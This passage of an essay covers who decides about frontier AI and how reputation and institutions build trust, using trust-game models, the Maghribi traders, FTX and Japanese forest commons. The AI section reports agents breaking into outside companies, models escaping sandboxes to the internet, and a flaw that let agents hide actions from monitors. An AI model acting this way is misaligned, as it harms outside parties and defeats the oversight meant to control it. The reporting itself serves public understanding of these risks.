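# Institutional design for collective decisions about powerful AI, and how institutions scale trust

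## Which decisions about powerful AI are collective, and who makes them now

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each builds models, which are large programs that pick up their abilities from data, first in a long and expensive stage called pretraining and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Many recent models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. A few executives decide when such a system is ready, and their decisions affect people who have never heard of them. Institutional design here is the study of how more people could take part in those decisions under known rules, and of what would justify relying on decision-makers one will never meet.

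### The choices at stake

A developer first decides whether to train a more capable model, and how much of that work to hand over to the models it already has. It then decides whether to release the new model to the public, to selected customers or only to its own staff. It can also decide to pause, by stopping a training run, withholding a finished model, or barring a new model from research on its successor. Somebody also has to decide what values the model acts on, such as which requests it refuses and how it handles a political dispute, and who gets the money it makes.

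Decisions about what values AI has and who gets the money from it attract less attention than decisions about pauses, but they may matter as much. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025) compared control of AI with control of Facebook's news feed. Whoever runs the feed can nudge opinion a little, and fairly visibly, while whoever runs an AI system that a whole country uses can shape everyone's interactions with it far more flexibly. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but most of the people whose lives the technology will change own none of it.

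*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Altman wrote the same day that society will soon have to decide how wide a capability gap it can accept.

### Why outsiders have a stake

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google reported three after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

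Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. This is a forecast by the head of Anthropic, which competes with the company at fault. But the attack itself shows that the harm falls on people who had no part in building the system and no say in how its makers tested it.

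Protection against such harm is a public good, which means that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Street lighting is an example, since it benefits even residents who didn't pay for it. A common-pool resource, such as a village well, is also hard to keep people from using, but use depletes it and so has to be limited. Public goods instead need somebody to pay for them, and people are tempted to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it.

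Lower risk from AI, like street lighting, benefits people who didn't pay for it. In a hypothetical case, a delay costs a developer $200 million in lost sales and cuts the expected damage to the world by $2 billion, of which the developer would have borne $50 million. The total benefit is ten times the cost, yet the developer ends up $150 million worse off. Competition makes delaying even less attractive, since customers may move to a rival that did not wait, and the rival's models can continue breaking into other people's servers.

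The companies describe their own position in much this way. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing in September hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's conduct gives a rough measure of the problem. Amodei wants a rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, but his company, acting alone, has adopted a wait of 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors, though Amodei says the period may lengthen.

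Amodei also thinks the benefits of caution can make up for its drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The evidence is his own recollection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but objects that a company that stays in front to pull others towards safety also pulls them into going faster.

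Countries face the same calculation as companies. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) considers the same rivalry but concludes that the United States should pause soon and try hard to negotiate. He argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so one country probably cannot get there alone. Much of the disagreement depends on how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely, which nobody knows.

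### Who decided in 2026

So far, AI companies have mostly made these decisions themselves. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which it ran, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Altman then raised with his staff the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be hard to reach.

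The next time OpenAI paused, it again made the decision itself, by its own standards. It paused training in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

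During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had exposed and restarted training on 1 October, eleven days after stopping it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

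OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The weaknesses they found included one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

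On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and had put off general release of some new frontier models until its defences against misuse improved. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

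In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic's delay took place, since they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training begins. The complaint is fair, but he also notes that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the date probably did move. Anthropic alone judges whether six weeks is enough. It has agreed to outside evaluation, and several developers have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but the companies keep the final decision.

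Amodei says that voluntary commitments are not enough and that regulators should have the power to stop the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

### Trust without acquaintance

For now, outsiders have little choice but to trust AI developers. To trust someone is to rely on them when they could gain by letting you down, as you do when you pay a mechanic for a repair you cannot inspect. The mechanic is trustworthy if he has the disposition or the incentive to honour that reliance, whether from pride in his work or fear of losing his licence. Trusting someone untrustworthy is a mistake, so the aim has to be for AI companies to act in ways that deserve trust, and for outsiders to have some way to tell whether they do, rather than simply for the public to trust them more.

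Trust often develops on its own among people who know each other. A community is a group held together by personal ties, shared values and knowledge of each other's conduct, without formal enforcement, such as neighbours who lend one another ladders. An institution is a set of explicit rules with assigned roles and some means of enforcing them. A public library, for example, has loan periods, librarians and fines, so it can lend to people its librarians have never met. Someone in Lagos or Lyon who worries about OpenAI's next training run has neither kind of assurance, because she does not know Altman and has no rule she could invoke against him.

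Even a trustworthy developer's decisions can lack legitimacy, which gives those who lose a reason to accept the outcome. A football team that concedes a penalty plays on because both sides accepted the referee and the rules before kick-off. No such agreement covers the decision to release a model. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* objects that a few countries develop, evaluate and govern many of the most influential systems, while societies that use them have little influence over the standards. That objection would hold even if OpenAI were entirely right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because it is about who decides.

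### An institutional problem as well as a technical one

Stephen Casper argued in a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong that it would still matter who operates AI systems even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of getting those systems to serve their operators' goals and intentions. In his view, alignment is sufficient for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts that either condition will hold. Transformative technologies have tended to spread, so he expects that some developers will sooner or later be reckless or malicious, and an obedient system makes a malicious operator more dangerous.

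He compares AI with nuclear technology. Power stations reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities, so the technical problem of making the technology do what its users want is close to solved. The danger of nuclear war remains, and its causes are institutional. He concludes that people who care about AI safety should put their effort into government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

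Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied in a comment on the essay that both jobs are necessary. He noted that some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions, yet nobody concludes that inventing strict precautions was a waste of time. Casper answered that alignment is more likely than not already good enough. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had set them in the summer of 2026, which counts against that answer. Casper's main argument still holds, because what followed each incident depended on who had the authority to stop the work, and on what terms.

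Ngo reaches a similar conclusion through politics. He observes that some people fear AI will bring anarchy by giving small groups the means to do enormous damage, for which the natural remedy is central control. Others fear concentrated power, so they see central control as the danger. A single agency that can veto releases would satisfy the first group and alarm the second. Ngo looks instead to the United States Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny through checks and balances, and he thinks such checks need to become more robust as AI becomes more powerful.

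But institutions may be too slow, or know too little, to be useful. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Ngo worries that rules can do harm, and blames regulation for the United States' failure to build abundant nuclear power. He doubts that any existing tool of government is strong enough to govern AI, and hopes that governments will use AI itself to do better. (He told his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about a fifth, and later marked one of his exhibits on the growth of bureaucracy as incorrect.) Another commenter on Casper's essay argued that systems much smarter than people would remove most of today's coordination problems, so present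 institutions matter for a few decades at most.

Every decision described here falls within those few decades, so the last point gives little comfort. Slowness is a real difficulty, but more in making rules than in applying them. A fire inspector can close a cinema the same evening because legislators settled the grounds years before. Ignorance looks harder to fix, because the companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. The public heard about Google's break-ins only after a newspaper asked. An institution that could inspect the developers and act on rules agreed beforehand would answer much of the objection, but someone would have to keep it honest, and someone would have to write the rules. This raises the questions of what makes distant decision-makers reliable and how a large number of people who disagree can reach one decision.

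## How reputation sustains trust in a community, and where it fails

Within a community, reputation often takes the place of contracts and courts. A plumber in a small town does careful work partly because the neighbours would hear about a careless job and hire someone else next year. Her customers can rely on her without inspecting the pipes, as long as news of bad work spreads and she cares enough about next year's business. A simple game from economics shows how much news and how much concern for the future this kind of trust requires.

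### The trust game

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, built a mathematical model of cooperation that rests on reputation. Before they add an institution to it, they work out what reputation can achieve alone. Some of the players, called actors, stay in the game indefinitely. The others, called choosers, play once and leave. In each round an actor may or may not meet a chooser. If they meet, the game goes like this:

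1. The chooser decides whether to trust the actor. Trusting costs the chooser something and benefits the actor.
2. If the chooser trusts, the actor either reciprocates, at a cost, or cheats. Reciprocating gives the chooser more than the trust cost.
3. The next round's choosers sometimes learn what the actor did. If they don't, the actor starts that round with no record.

In the plumber's case, the customer who pays in advance is the chooser, and to reciprocate, the plumber must spend the extra hour that a careful job takes.

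In any single round, an actor gains more by cheating, because the cheat keeps the whole benefit and the honest actor gives some of it up. Honesty can leave the actor better off only through gains in later rounds, so the choice depends on the actor's patience, which economists call a discount factor and measure from 0 to 1. Someone with a patience of 0.8 values £10 in the next round as much as £8 now. Patience differs from person to person, and nobody can see anyone else's.

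Lie-Panis and colleagues show that cooperation can then settle into only one pattern. Choosers trust actors known to have reciprocated and refuse those known to have cheated. Patient actors always reciprocate and impatient ones always cheat, so a chooser can infer from a good record that the actor is patient and will reciprocate again.

How patient an actor has to be follows from comparing the cost of honesty with its reward. Call the cost of reciprocating c1. The reward comes a round later, and only if the actor meets another chooser (probability q) and that chooser has learned of the good deed (probability p1). The actor then receives r, the benefit of being trusted. All of r counts, because an actor who earns trust today is still free to cheat tomorrow. In the most favourable case, where choosers never trust anyone without a record, the average reward is p1 × q × r, and the actor discounts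 it for the delay. Honesty is worth its cost if

patience ≥ c1 / (p1 × q × r).

Lie-Panis and colleagues call the right-hand side the difficulty of cooperation. It rises when honesty requires a larger sacrifice or when fewer people hear about it. Once it reaches 1, nobody is patient enough to cooperate.

In their calculations, Lie-Panis and colleagues set q at 0.5, r at 2 and p1 at 0.25, which makes the average reward 0.25. If reciprocating costs 0.2, an actor needs a patience of 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8, which some people will have and others won't. If it costs 0.3, the actor needs a patience of 1.2, which is impossible. Yet with the other values they use, a kept promise at that cost would leave the actor 1.7 ahead and the chooser 0.7 ahead. Both miss out on these gains because the chooser has good reason to expect cheating.

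The favourable case is also slightly unrealistic, because if choosers never trusted anyone without a record, no newcomer could earn one. But trusting newcomers weakens the incentive to be honest, since a good record is worth less when people without one are trusted anyway. If choosers trust everyone without a record, the patience needed at a cost of 0.2 rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

### What happens as a group grows

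The formula does not include group size. Growth matters mainly because it tends to lower p1, the chance that the person deciding whether to trust you has heard how you behaved. Lie-Panis and colleagues note that in large societies people often deal with strangers they meet only once, and news of anyone's conduct does not travel far.

Suppose each member of a group hears how 50 others behaved. In a group of 200, a randomly chosen partner has a one in four chance of knowing your record, as in the example above. If the group grows to 250, the chance falls to one in five. At a cost of 0.2, the patience needed then rises from 0.8 to 1, which makes cooperation impossible even if the 50 newcomers are as patient as everyone else.

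Real groups have ways to slow this decline. Members can write letters or publish reviews, which spread news further than gossip. Lie-Panis and colleagues also point out that many large societies divide people into smaller units, where reputation still counts. A plumber in London, for example, may depend on her reputation on a single street.

Higher stakes weaken reputation just as larger numbers of people do, because people have more to lose by being honest. Reputation is less reliable with frontier developers because holding back a model is expensive and outsiders can seldom check safety work such as OpenAI's repairs to its safeguards. It may still deter a developer from doing something that everyone would notice, but it gives much less reason to take care where outsiders can't see.

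The game is also simpler than real life, because its observers never lie or disagree about whether an act was fair, and its actors differ only in patience. It shows what reputation could achieve if news were scarce but always accurate.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, had a storeroom, the Geniza, where it kept old papers that might mention God.

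A merchant in Egypt who shipped pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it. He could not see what price it fetched, so the agent could under-report the takings, neglect the work or disappear with the cargo. In 1989 the economist Avner Greif proposed, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, that the traders dealt with this through what he called a coalition, in which they mostly hired one another as agents and exchanged news of each other's conduct by letter. An agent who cheated one of them could expect to lose work from the others too.

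*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) uses self-interest to explain why a merchant in Palermo would turn away a capable agent who had cheated somebody in Tunisia. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. Each merchant is therefore better off avoiding him, and nobody needs to punish merchants who hire him anyway. But this works only if merchants expect each other to avoid agents who have cheated. If they expect only the victim to do so, an old offence gives the others no reason to stay away. Greif thinks that twelfth-century Genoa was closer to this second pattern, and that its merchants relied more on courts.

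Greif's evidence includes the letters of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been" and that nobody in the region would go into business with him. In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him, although they were not involved in the dispute. A third trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the associate, although no law required it and he meant to do less business with him in future. According to Greif, Khallūf wanted to protect his reputation with everyone else.

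Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They find that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition existed. In their view, the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents overseas. Some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that Maghribi merchants combined reputation and law much as European merchants did. They read Khallūf's generosity as an attempt to end an unsatisfactory partnership without complications.

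Greif replies that it was mainly reputation that kept agents honest. He says he never denied that the traders also used courts, which helped in other ways, such as registering agreements and making misconduct public. He also disputes his critics' reading of the documents. He points out that the word they take to mean the court of law where Abūn faced his accusers, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, including a reception hall. The lawsuit that Edwards and Ogilvie connect with Khallūf's generosity took place twelve years later and was about the accounts.

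He supports his case by counting that about 15 per cent of the content of the letters discusses how other traders behaved, and that at most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection are court records of trade disputes. He also finds that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. An agent who also traded on his own account had money with other members, as Yaḥyā did, so they could punish him for cheating without going to court.

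The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks. Greif acknowledges that courts can deter cheating so well that few people need to sue. Edwards and Ogilvie add that the records may be incomplete, because the synagogue's rule covered papers in Hebrew characters and Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script. Greif answers that the Geniza holds plenty of Arabic papers and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. He also has evidence that those courts were weak. One merchant formed a partnership in about 1075, could not get accounts or money from his partner, and took legal steps only in 1085, when he heard that the man was in Fustat. Jewish courts also awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payment, so a merchant could hardly count on them to keep an agent honest.

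The two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. On the web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif records that Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcement in 2008, one means alongside reputation in 2009, and a last resort in 2012. Greif is a party to the dispute, but he quotes their words. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), the historian Jessica Goldberg takes a position between the two sides. She holds that the business community, acting as a group, helped to enforce agreements, though in a different role from the one Greif proposed.

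So the traders are reasonable evidence that reputation can support trade over long distances, but poor evidence that it can do so with no law behind it. They also show that news can still spread in a fairly large group. The two leading merchants of the century had more than 550 associates between them. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein 2019), which draws on over 200 of the letters, argues that the traders formed a small-world network, made up of tight clusters linked by a few of their members. News can cross such a network in a few steps, which lets many distant traders do business with little or no help from public courts. If this is right, how a group is connected matters as much as how large it is.

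Even where reputation worked for the Maghribis, it could harm people who had done nothing wrong. According to Goldberg's earlier research, which Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his business connections. A trader could lose his living over a rumour before anyone had established the facts, and news of his acquittal did not spread as well as the accusation.

Reliance on reputation also gave members a reason to exclude outsiders. An agent who did not expect further work from the group had less to lose by cheating, so he was a riskier choice than a member of equal ability. Greif notes that the Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world the most profitable, yet did not hire Italian Jewish traders as agents. They lacked a safe way to trust the people who could have helped them pursue that trade.

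Reputation also did little to restrain people who no longer needed it. A merchant named Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with valuable goods. There the brother became the student of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled. The authorities seized the goods, the brother bribed officials to get them back, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court to help him recover them. Greif suggests that the brother saw his future in alchemy. In the terms of the game, q had dropped close to zero, because a man who has left trade gains nothing from being trusted as a trader.

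### Effective altruism after FTX

Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers, faced similar difficulties in 2022. One of its best-known donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Many members had trusted him because other members seemed to. By several accounts he had a history of breaking rules, and colleagues at Alameda, his trading firm, had parted from him bitterly early on. People who raised concerns got little attention, and others kept quiet because they feared becoming outcasts. In the trust game, p1 is the chance that the next chooser finds out, which is lower than the chance that anyone does. Here, some people knew enough to worry, but the warning did not reach most of those deciding whether to rely on him.

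Some members concluded that a community can rely on trust by default only while it is small. They reasoned partly that people in a small group with little money have few reasons to pretend that they want to help others. Once a movement offers well-paid jobs and large grants, people can profit from saying that they want to help, so saying it is weaker evidence that they mean it. The stakes had also grown. It may be sensible to trust a colleague not to steal your wallet, but that does not justify letting him run a large company or charity without oversight, where dishonesty with other people's billions could make him a fortune.

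On this view, high trust can be naive or verified. Naive trust rests on the assumption that people will behave well, while verified trust rests on arrangements that make cheating difficult and penalise it. Verified trust can feel just as relaxed to the people involved. At one graduate school, students left their wallets on their desks during long meetings. After a theft, the school warned that it would check the security cameras if it had to, and at least one student had never realised that there were any. Someone also reviewed the time sheets used to pay students, and questioned a student who had claimed, truthfully, to have worked two sixteen-hour days in one week.

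A movement that wants verified trust needs something similar. It could make membership explicit, vet organisations, and put someone in charge who answers to the members. Or it could stop trying to be one worldwide community and let people form small local groups whose members know each other. One objection to the second option was that friendships keep volunteers involved, especially far from the big cities. The reply was that nobody had proposed ending friendships, and that people can have them without a worldwide community.

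Other members argued for keeping trust high, because low trust makes it harder to cooperate and delegate. This is a serious drawback. A funder who trusts a researcher can approve a grant after one conversation and let her work, while one who doesn't may want references, progress reports and receipts, and will need to pay someone to read them. Small projects may then cost more to check than they are worth, and people with unusual ideas may give up.

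The reply was that governance and trust can grow together. A charity whose treasurer is audited every year can safely leave her in charge of a larger budget, because the audit gives people new grounds to trust her. This seems right for large sums, as with a billion-dollar donor, where checks cost little compared with what a dishonest person could take. The case for informal trust is stronger where little is at stake and people can easily see what others do, as in a shared office.

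The FTX case does not show how large a community can grow before reputation stops sustaining trust. FTX's major investors did not know what was happening either, even though the money they had at stake gave them a strong reason to ask questions. A smaller community of donors and charities might also have missed it, since none of them was checking the exchange's books. Verification helps only if someone looks in the right place, and it depends on the honesty of whoever watches the cameras and reads the time sheets.

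## How formal institutions extend trust to strangers

Airline passengers can rely on mechanics they will never meet because supervisors check the mechanics' work and regulators can punish an airline that skimps on it. But an inspector can sign a form without opening the engine, or take a bribe to overlook a fault. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and his question applies to any rules that need someone to enforce them.

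Economists call this problem second-order free riding, in which people leave others to enforce the rules, or take bribes while enforcing them. The problem seems circular, because people set up enforcement when they cannot count on one another to behave well, yet enforcement works only if the enforcers behave well. Hiring a supervisor to watch the inspector does not obviously help, because someone then has to watch the supervisor.

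### Detectives in the forest

Mountain villages in Japan made rules for sharing forests and grasslands. An economist cited in the Japan Times' *Fuji meet wrestles with issues common to commons worldwide* (2013) dates the first rules to around the twelfth century. *The Medieval Origins of Common Land in Japan* dates the start of regulation in central Japan to the fourteenth century, when farmland was expanding and uncultivated land was growing scarce. The Japan Times article reports that about half of the country's forests and grasslands were commons in the Edo period (1603–1867), compared with about a tenth in 2013.

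Villagers depended on these forests for timber, thatch, animal fodder and winter fuel. Each household gained by cutting a little more than its share, and neighbours busy with their own work could not see who did. The villages gave each household particular zones, which rotated every year, and set "mountain opening days" before which nobody could harvest. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* describes how they also hired detectives to patrol on horseback. A detective could demand cash and sake from anyone he caught, and the village could add heavier penalties, up to banishment. According to Rosano's summary of Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*, detectives could keep the cash and sake. Offenders also lost what they had cut, and had to pay the village a fine to get their tools and horses back. Compliance was very high, though some people still broke the rules.

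Without detectives, the villagers' own punishments would have been clumsy. According to *12.4 The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter from the UN's food agency (FAO), people who share a resource have few ways to punish a cheat if all they can do is stop cooperating themselves. A household that answers a neighbour's theft by cutting more trees damages the forest for everyone, including those who kept the rules.

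Lie-Panis and colleagues treat the detectives as an example of social leverage, which means using weak reputational pressure on an easy, visible task to create strong incentives on a hard, hidden one. Suppose a village of 60 households hires three detectives. The villagers then mainly need to know whether three people are doing their job, instead of what all 60 households do in the forest. A detective who fined someone unfairly would soon face complaints, because the victim would tell the neighbours. Ostrom found that in such communities a monitor who caught offenders gained prestige, and that villagers could easily dismiss one who slacked.

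Letting the detective keep the sake gave him a reason to patrol, but also a reason to accuse innocent people. And if he may lawfully accept sake from an offender, a bribe to look away is hard to tell from a fine. The villagers could notice an unfair penalty more easily than a bribe, since both parties to a bribe want to hide it. The villages therefore illustrate social leverage but do not prove that it kept the detectives honest. Lie-Panis and colleagues do not compare them with similar villages that hired nobody.

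### Adding an institution to the trust game

They do work out when the idea should succeed, by adding a second choice to the trust game. An actor who meets no chooser in a round can contribute to an institution at a cost of c2 or leave that to others. A plumber with no customer one afternoon might spend an hour helping a traders' association that inspects jobs and fines bad work. She benefits only if the next round's choosers, who trust people who contribute, learn of her contribution, which happens with probability p2.

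Choosers have a reason to trust people who contribute. Contributing means giving something up now for a later benefit, so it is a sign of patience, and patient people tend to do honest work. The sign is imperfect because some people are patient enough to contribute but still cheat their customers. Trusting contributors makes sense only if enough of them reciprocate to outweigh the losses from trusting them.

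The institution multiplies what it receives by an efficiency factor, ρ. If ρ is 3, a contribution worth £1 produces incentives worth £3. The institution can spend them on a reward (β) for actors who reciprocate, a penalty (γ) for those who cheat, or monitoring, which raises the chance that the next choosers hear what an actor did by an amount π1. If a share s of actors contribute whenever they can, the budget for each trust game is

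β + γ + (c1 × π1) = ρ × c2 × s × (1 − q) / q.

As before, c1 is the cost of reciprocating, p1 the chance that news of it reaches the next chooser, q the chance of meeting a chooser and r the benefit of being trusted. An actor now reciprocates if

patience ≥ (c1 − β − γ) / ((p1 + π1) × q × [r − γ − θ × (c1 − β − γ)])

and contributes if

patience ≥ c2 / (q × [p2 × (r − γ) − (p1 + π1) × θ × c2]).

Here θ is the chance that choosers trust someone without a record. If θ is zero, the terms containing it drop out, and the condition for reciprocating looks much like the one without an institution. Rewards and penalties reduce what people lose on net by being honest, while monitoring makes honesty more likely to earn them a good reputation. The penalty also makes trust slightly less valuable, because anyone who plans to cheat later will incur it.

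The following example shows the size of the effect, using figures calculated from these formulas. The figures do not appear in the paper, though most of the settings do. Reciprocating costs 0.3, which without an institution would require a patience of 1.2, which is impossible. Contributing costs 0.1, the next choosers learn of it with probability 0.75, and efficiency is 3. If 60 per cent of actors contribute when they can, and q is 0.5, the budget per trust game is 3 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.18.

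If the institution spends all of this on penalties, the net cost of honesty falls from 0.3 to 0.12. The patience needed to reciprocate is then 0.12 / (0.25 × 0.5 × 1.82), or about 0.53, which many people could have. Contributing requires a patience of only 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.75 × 1.82), or about 0.15. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Case | Penalty for cheating | Patience needed to reciprocate | Patience needed to contribute |
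|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 0 | 1.2 (impossible) | – |
| Efficiency 3, 60% contribute, all spent on penalties | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Same, but half spent on monitoring | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Efficiency 3, only 20% contribute, all spent on penalties | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Efficiency 1/3, 60% contribute, all spent on penalties | 0.02 | 1.13 (impossible) | 0.13 |

Anyone with a patience between 0.15 and 0.53 contributes to the inspections but still cheats customers, so the example works only if such people are not too common. In the paper's settings, a chooser gives up 0.3 to trust someone and receives 1 if the work is honest, so at least 30 per cent of known contributors have to reciprocate. If fewer do, choosers stop trusting contributors, and then nobody has a reason to contribute.

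In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, splitting the budget between penalties and monitoring works better than spending it all on penalties, because each makes the other more useful. The size of the advantage depends on the cost of monitoring, which they say they set arbitrarily.

### When an institution is worth having

Lie-Panis and colleagues calculated how often people would cooperate at many levels of patience and difficulty. They split the budget equally between penalties and monitoring, and assumed that contributing has a third of the cost of reciprocating and that news of it is three times as likely to reach the next chooser. With no institution, cooperation falls quickly as difficulty rises and stops at a difficulty of 1. An institution with an efficiency of 1/3 hardly changes that. With an efficiency of 3, cooperation continues at difficulties above 1, and in some cases above 3, if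 the population is patient enough to supply contributors.

They also found that an institution wastes resources where cooperation is easy and people are very patient, because almost everyone would have been honest without it. The loss in their calculations is at most 1 per cent, partly because they tied the cost of contributing to the cost of reciprocating. This makes an institution that guards against a small temptation automatically cheap. A real inspectorate has to pay salaries and rent however honest people are, so a group that already cooperates well could lose much more than 1 per cent by setting one up.

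Real institutions often increase their leverage by giving enforcement to a few specialists, whose lapses are easier to spot than those of a crowd. They also add layers. In aviation, supervisors check mechanics, an airline's safety department checks the supervisors, a national authority audits the airline, and elected politicians answer for the authority. Lie-Panis argues that each layer has fewer people to watch than the one below, and that their actions are more visible. The chain can therefore end with the public, which can watch one minister but not thousands of mechanics.

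However, having fewer people to watch helps only if their failures come to light, and a long chain can hide those failures. Voters can see whether a minister has resigned but not whether a bolt is tight. If an audit is superficial, everyone above the auditor may look diligent until an accident happens.

### One judge in place of many

In the trust game, people who hear about an act always agree on whether it was honest. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) modeled what happens when people disagree. Everyone in the model repeatedly has the chance to help everyone else, and the giver loses less than the recipient gains. Cooperators help people they think good and refuse people they think bad, while defectors never help. People copy those who do better than themselves, so a successful strategy tends to spread.

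The main case uses a strict rule for judging others. Anyone who helps a good person or refuses to help a bad one is good, and anyone who does the opposite is bad. This rule fails if everyone judges privately. Suppose Anna sees Ben cheat and later refuses to help him. Clara missed the cheating and still thinks well of Ben, so she thinks less of Anna for refusing. When David helps Anna, Clara thinks less of him too. Honest mistakes have the same effect. Eventually, half the population thinks well of each person and half thinks badly, whatever that person does. Defectors then receive as much help as cooperators without helping anyone, so their strategy spreads until nobody helps anybody.

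A single public judge prevents this, even one without police or money to hand out. The judge observes what people do and announces who is good and who is bad. Anna can then refuse Ben without harming her own reputation, because everyone has heard the same verdict on him. Even if the judge has an error rate of 5 per cent, Kessinger and Plotkin's formulas give cooperators a good reputation 95 per cent of the time and defectors 9.5 per cent of the time. Cooperation then survives as long as the recipient gains at least 11 per cent more from help than the giver loses by providing it.

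People still have to accept the judge's verdicts over their own impressions. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) found that this habit can spread by imitation, depending on how many members the institution has and how much bad behaviour it tolerates.

Kessinger and Plotkin compare their judge with the International Criminal Court, which can issue arrest warrants but has no police and relies on member states to carry them out. They also mention the medieval Church, which could excommunicate a king but depended on his subjects and rivals to make him suffer for it. Such bodies do exist, but the comparison does not show how well they work. A state that likes the accused may ignore the warrant.

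### Paying the judge and keeping the judge honest

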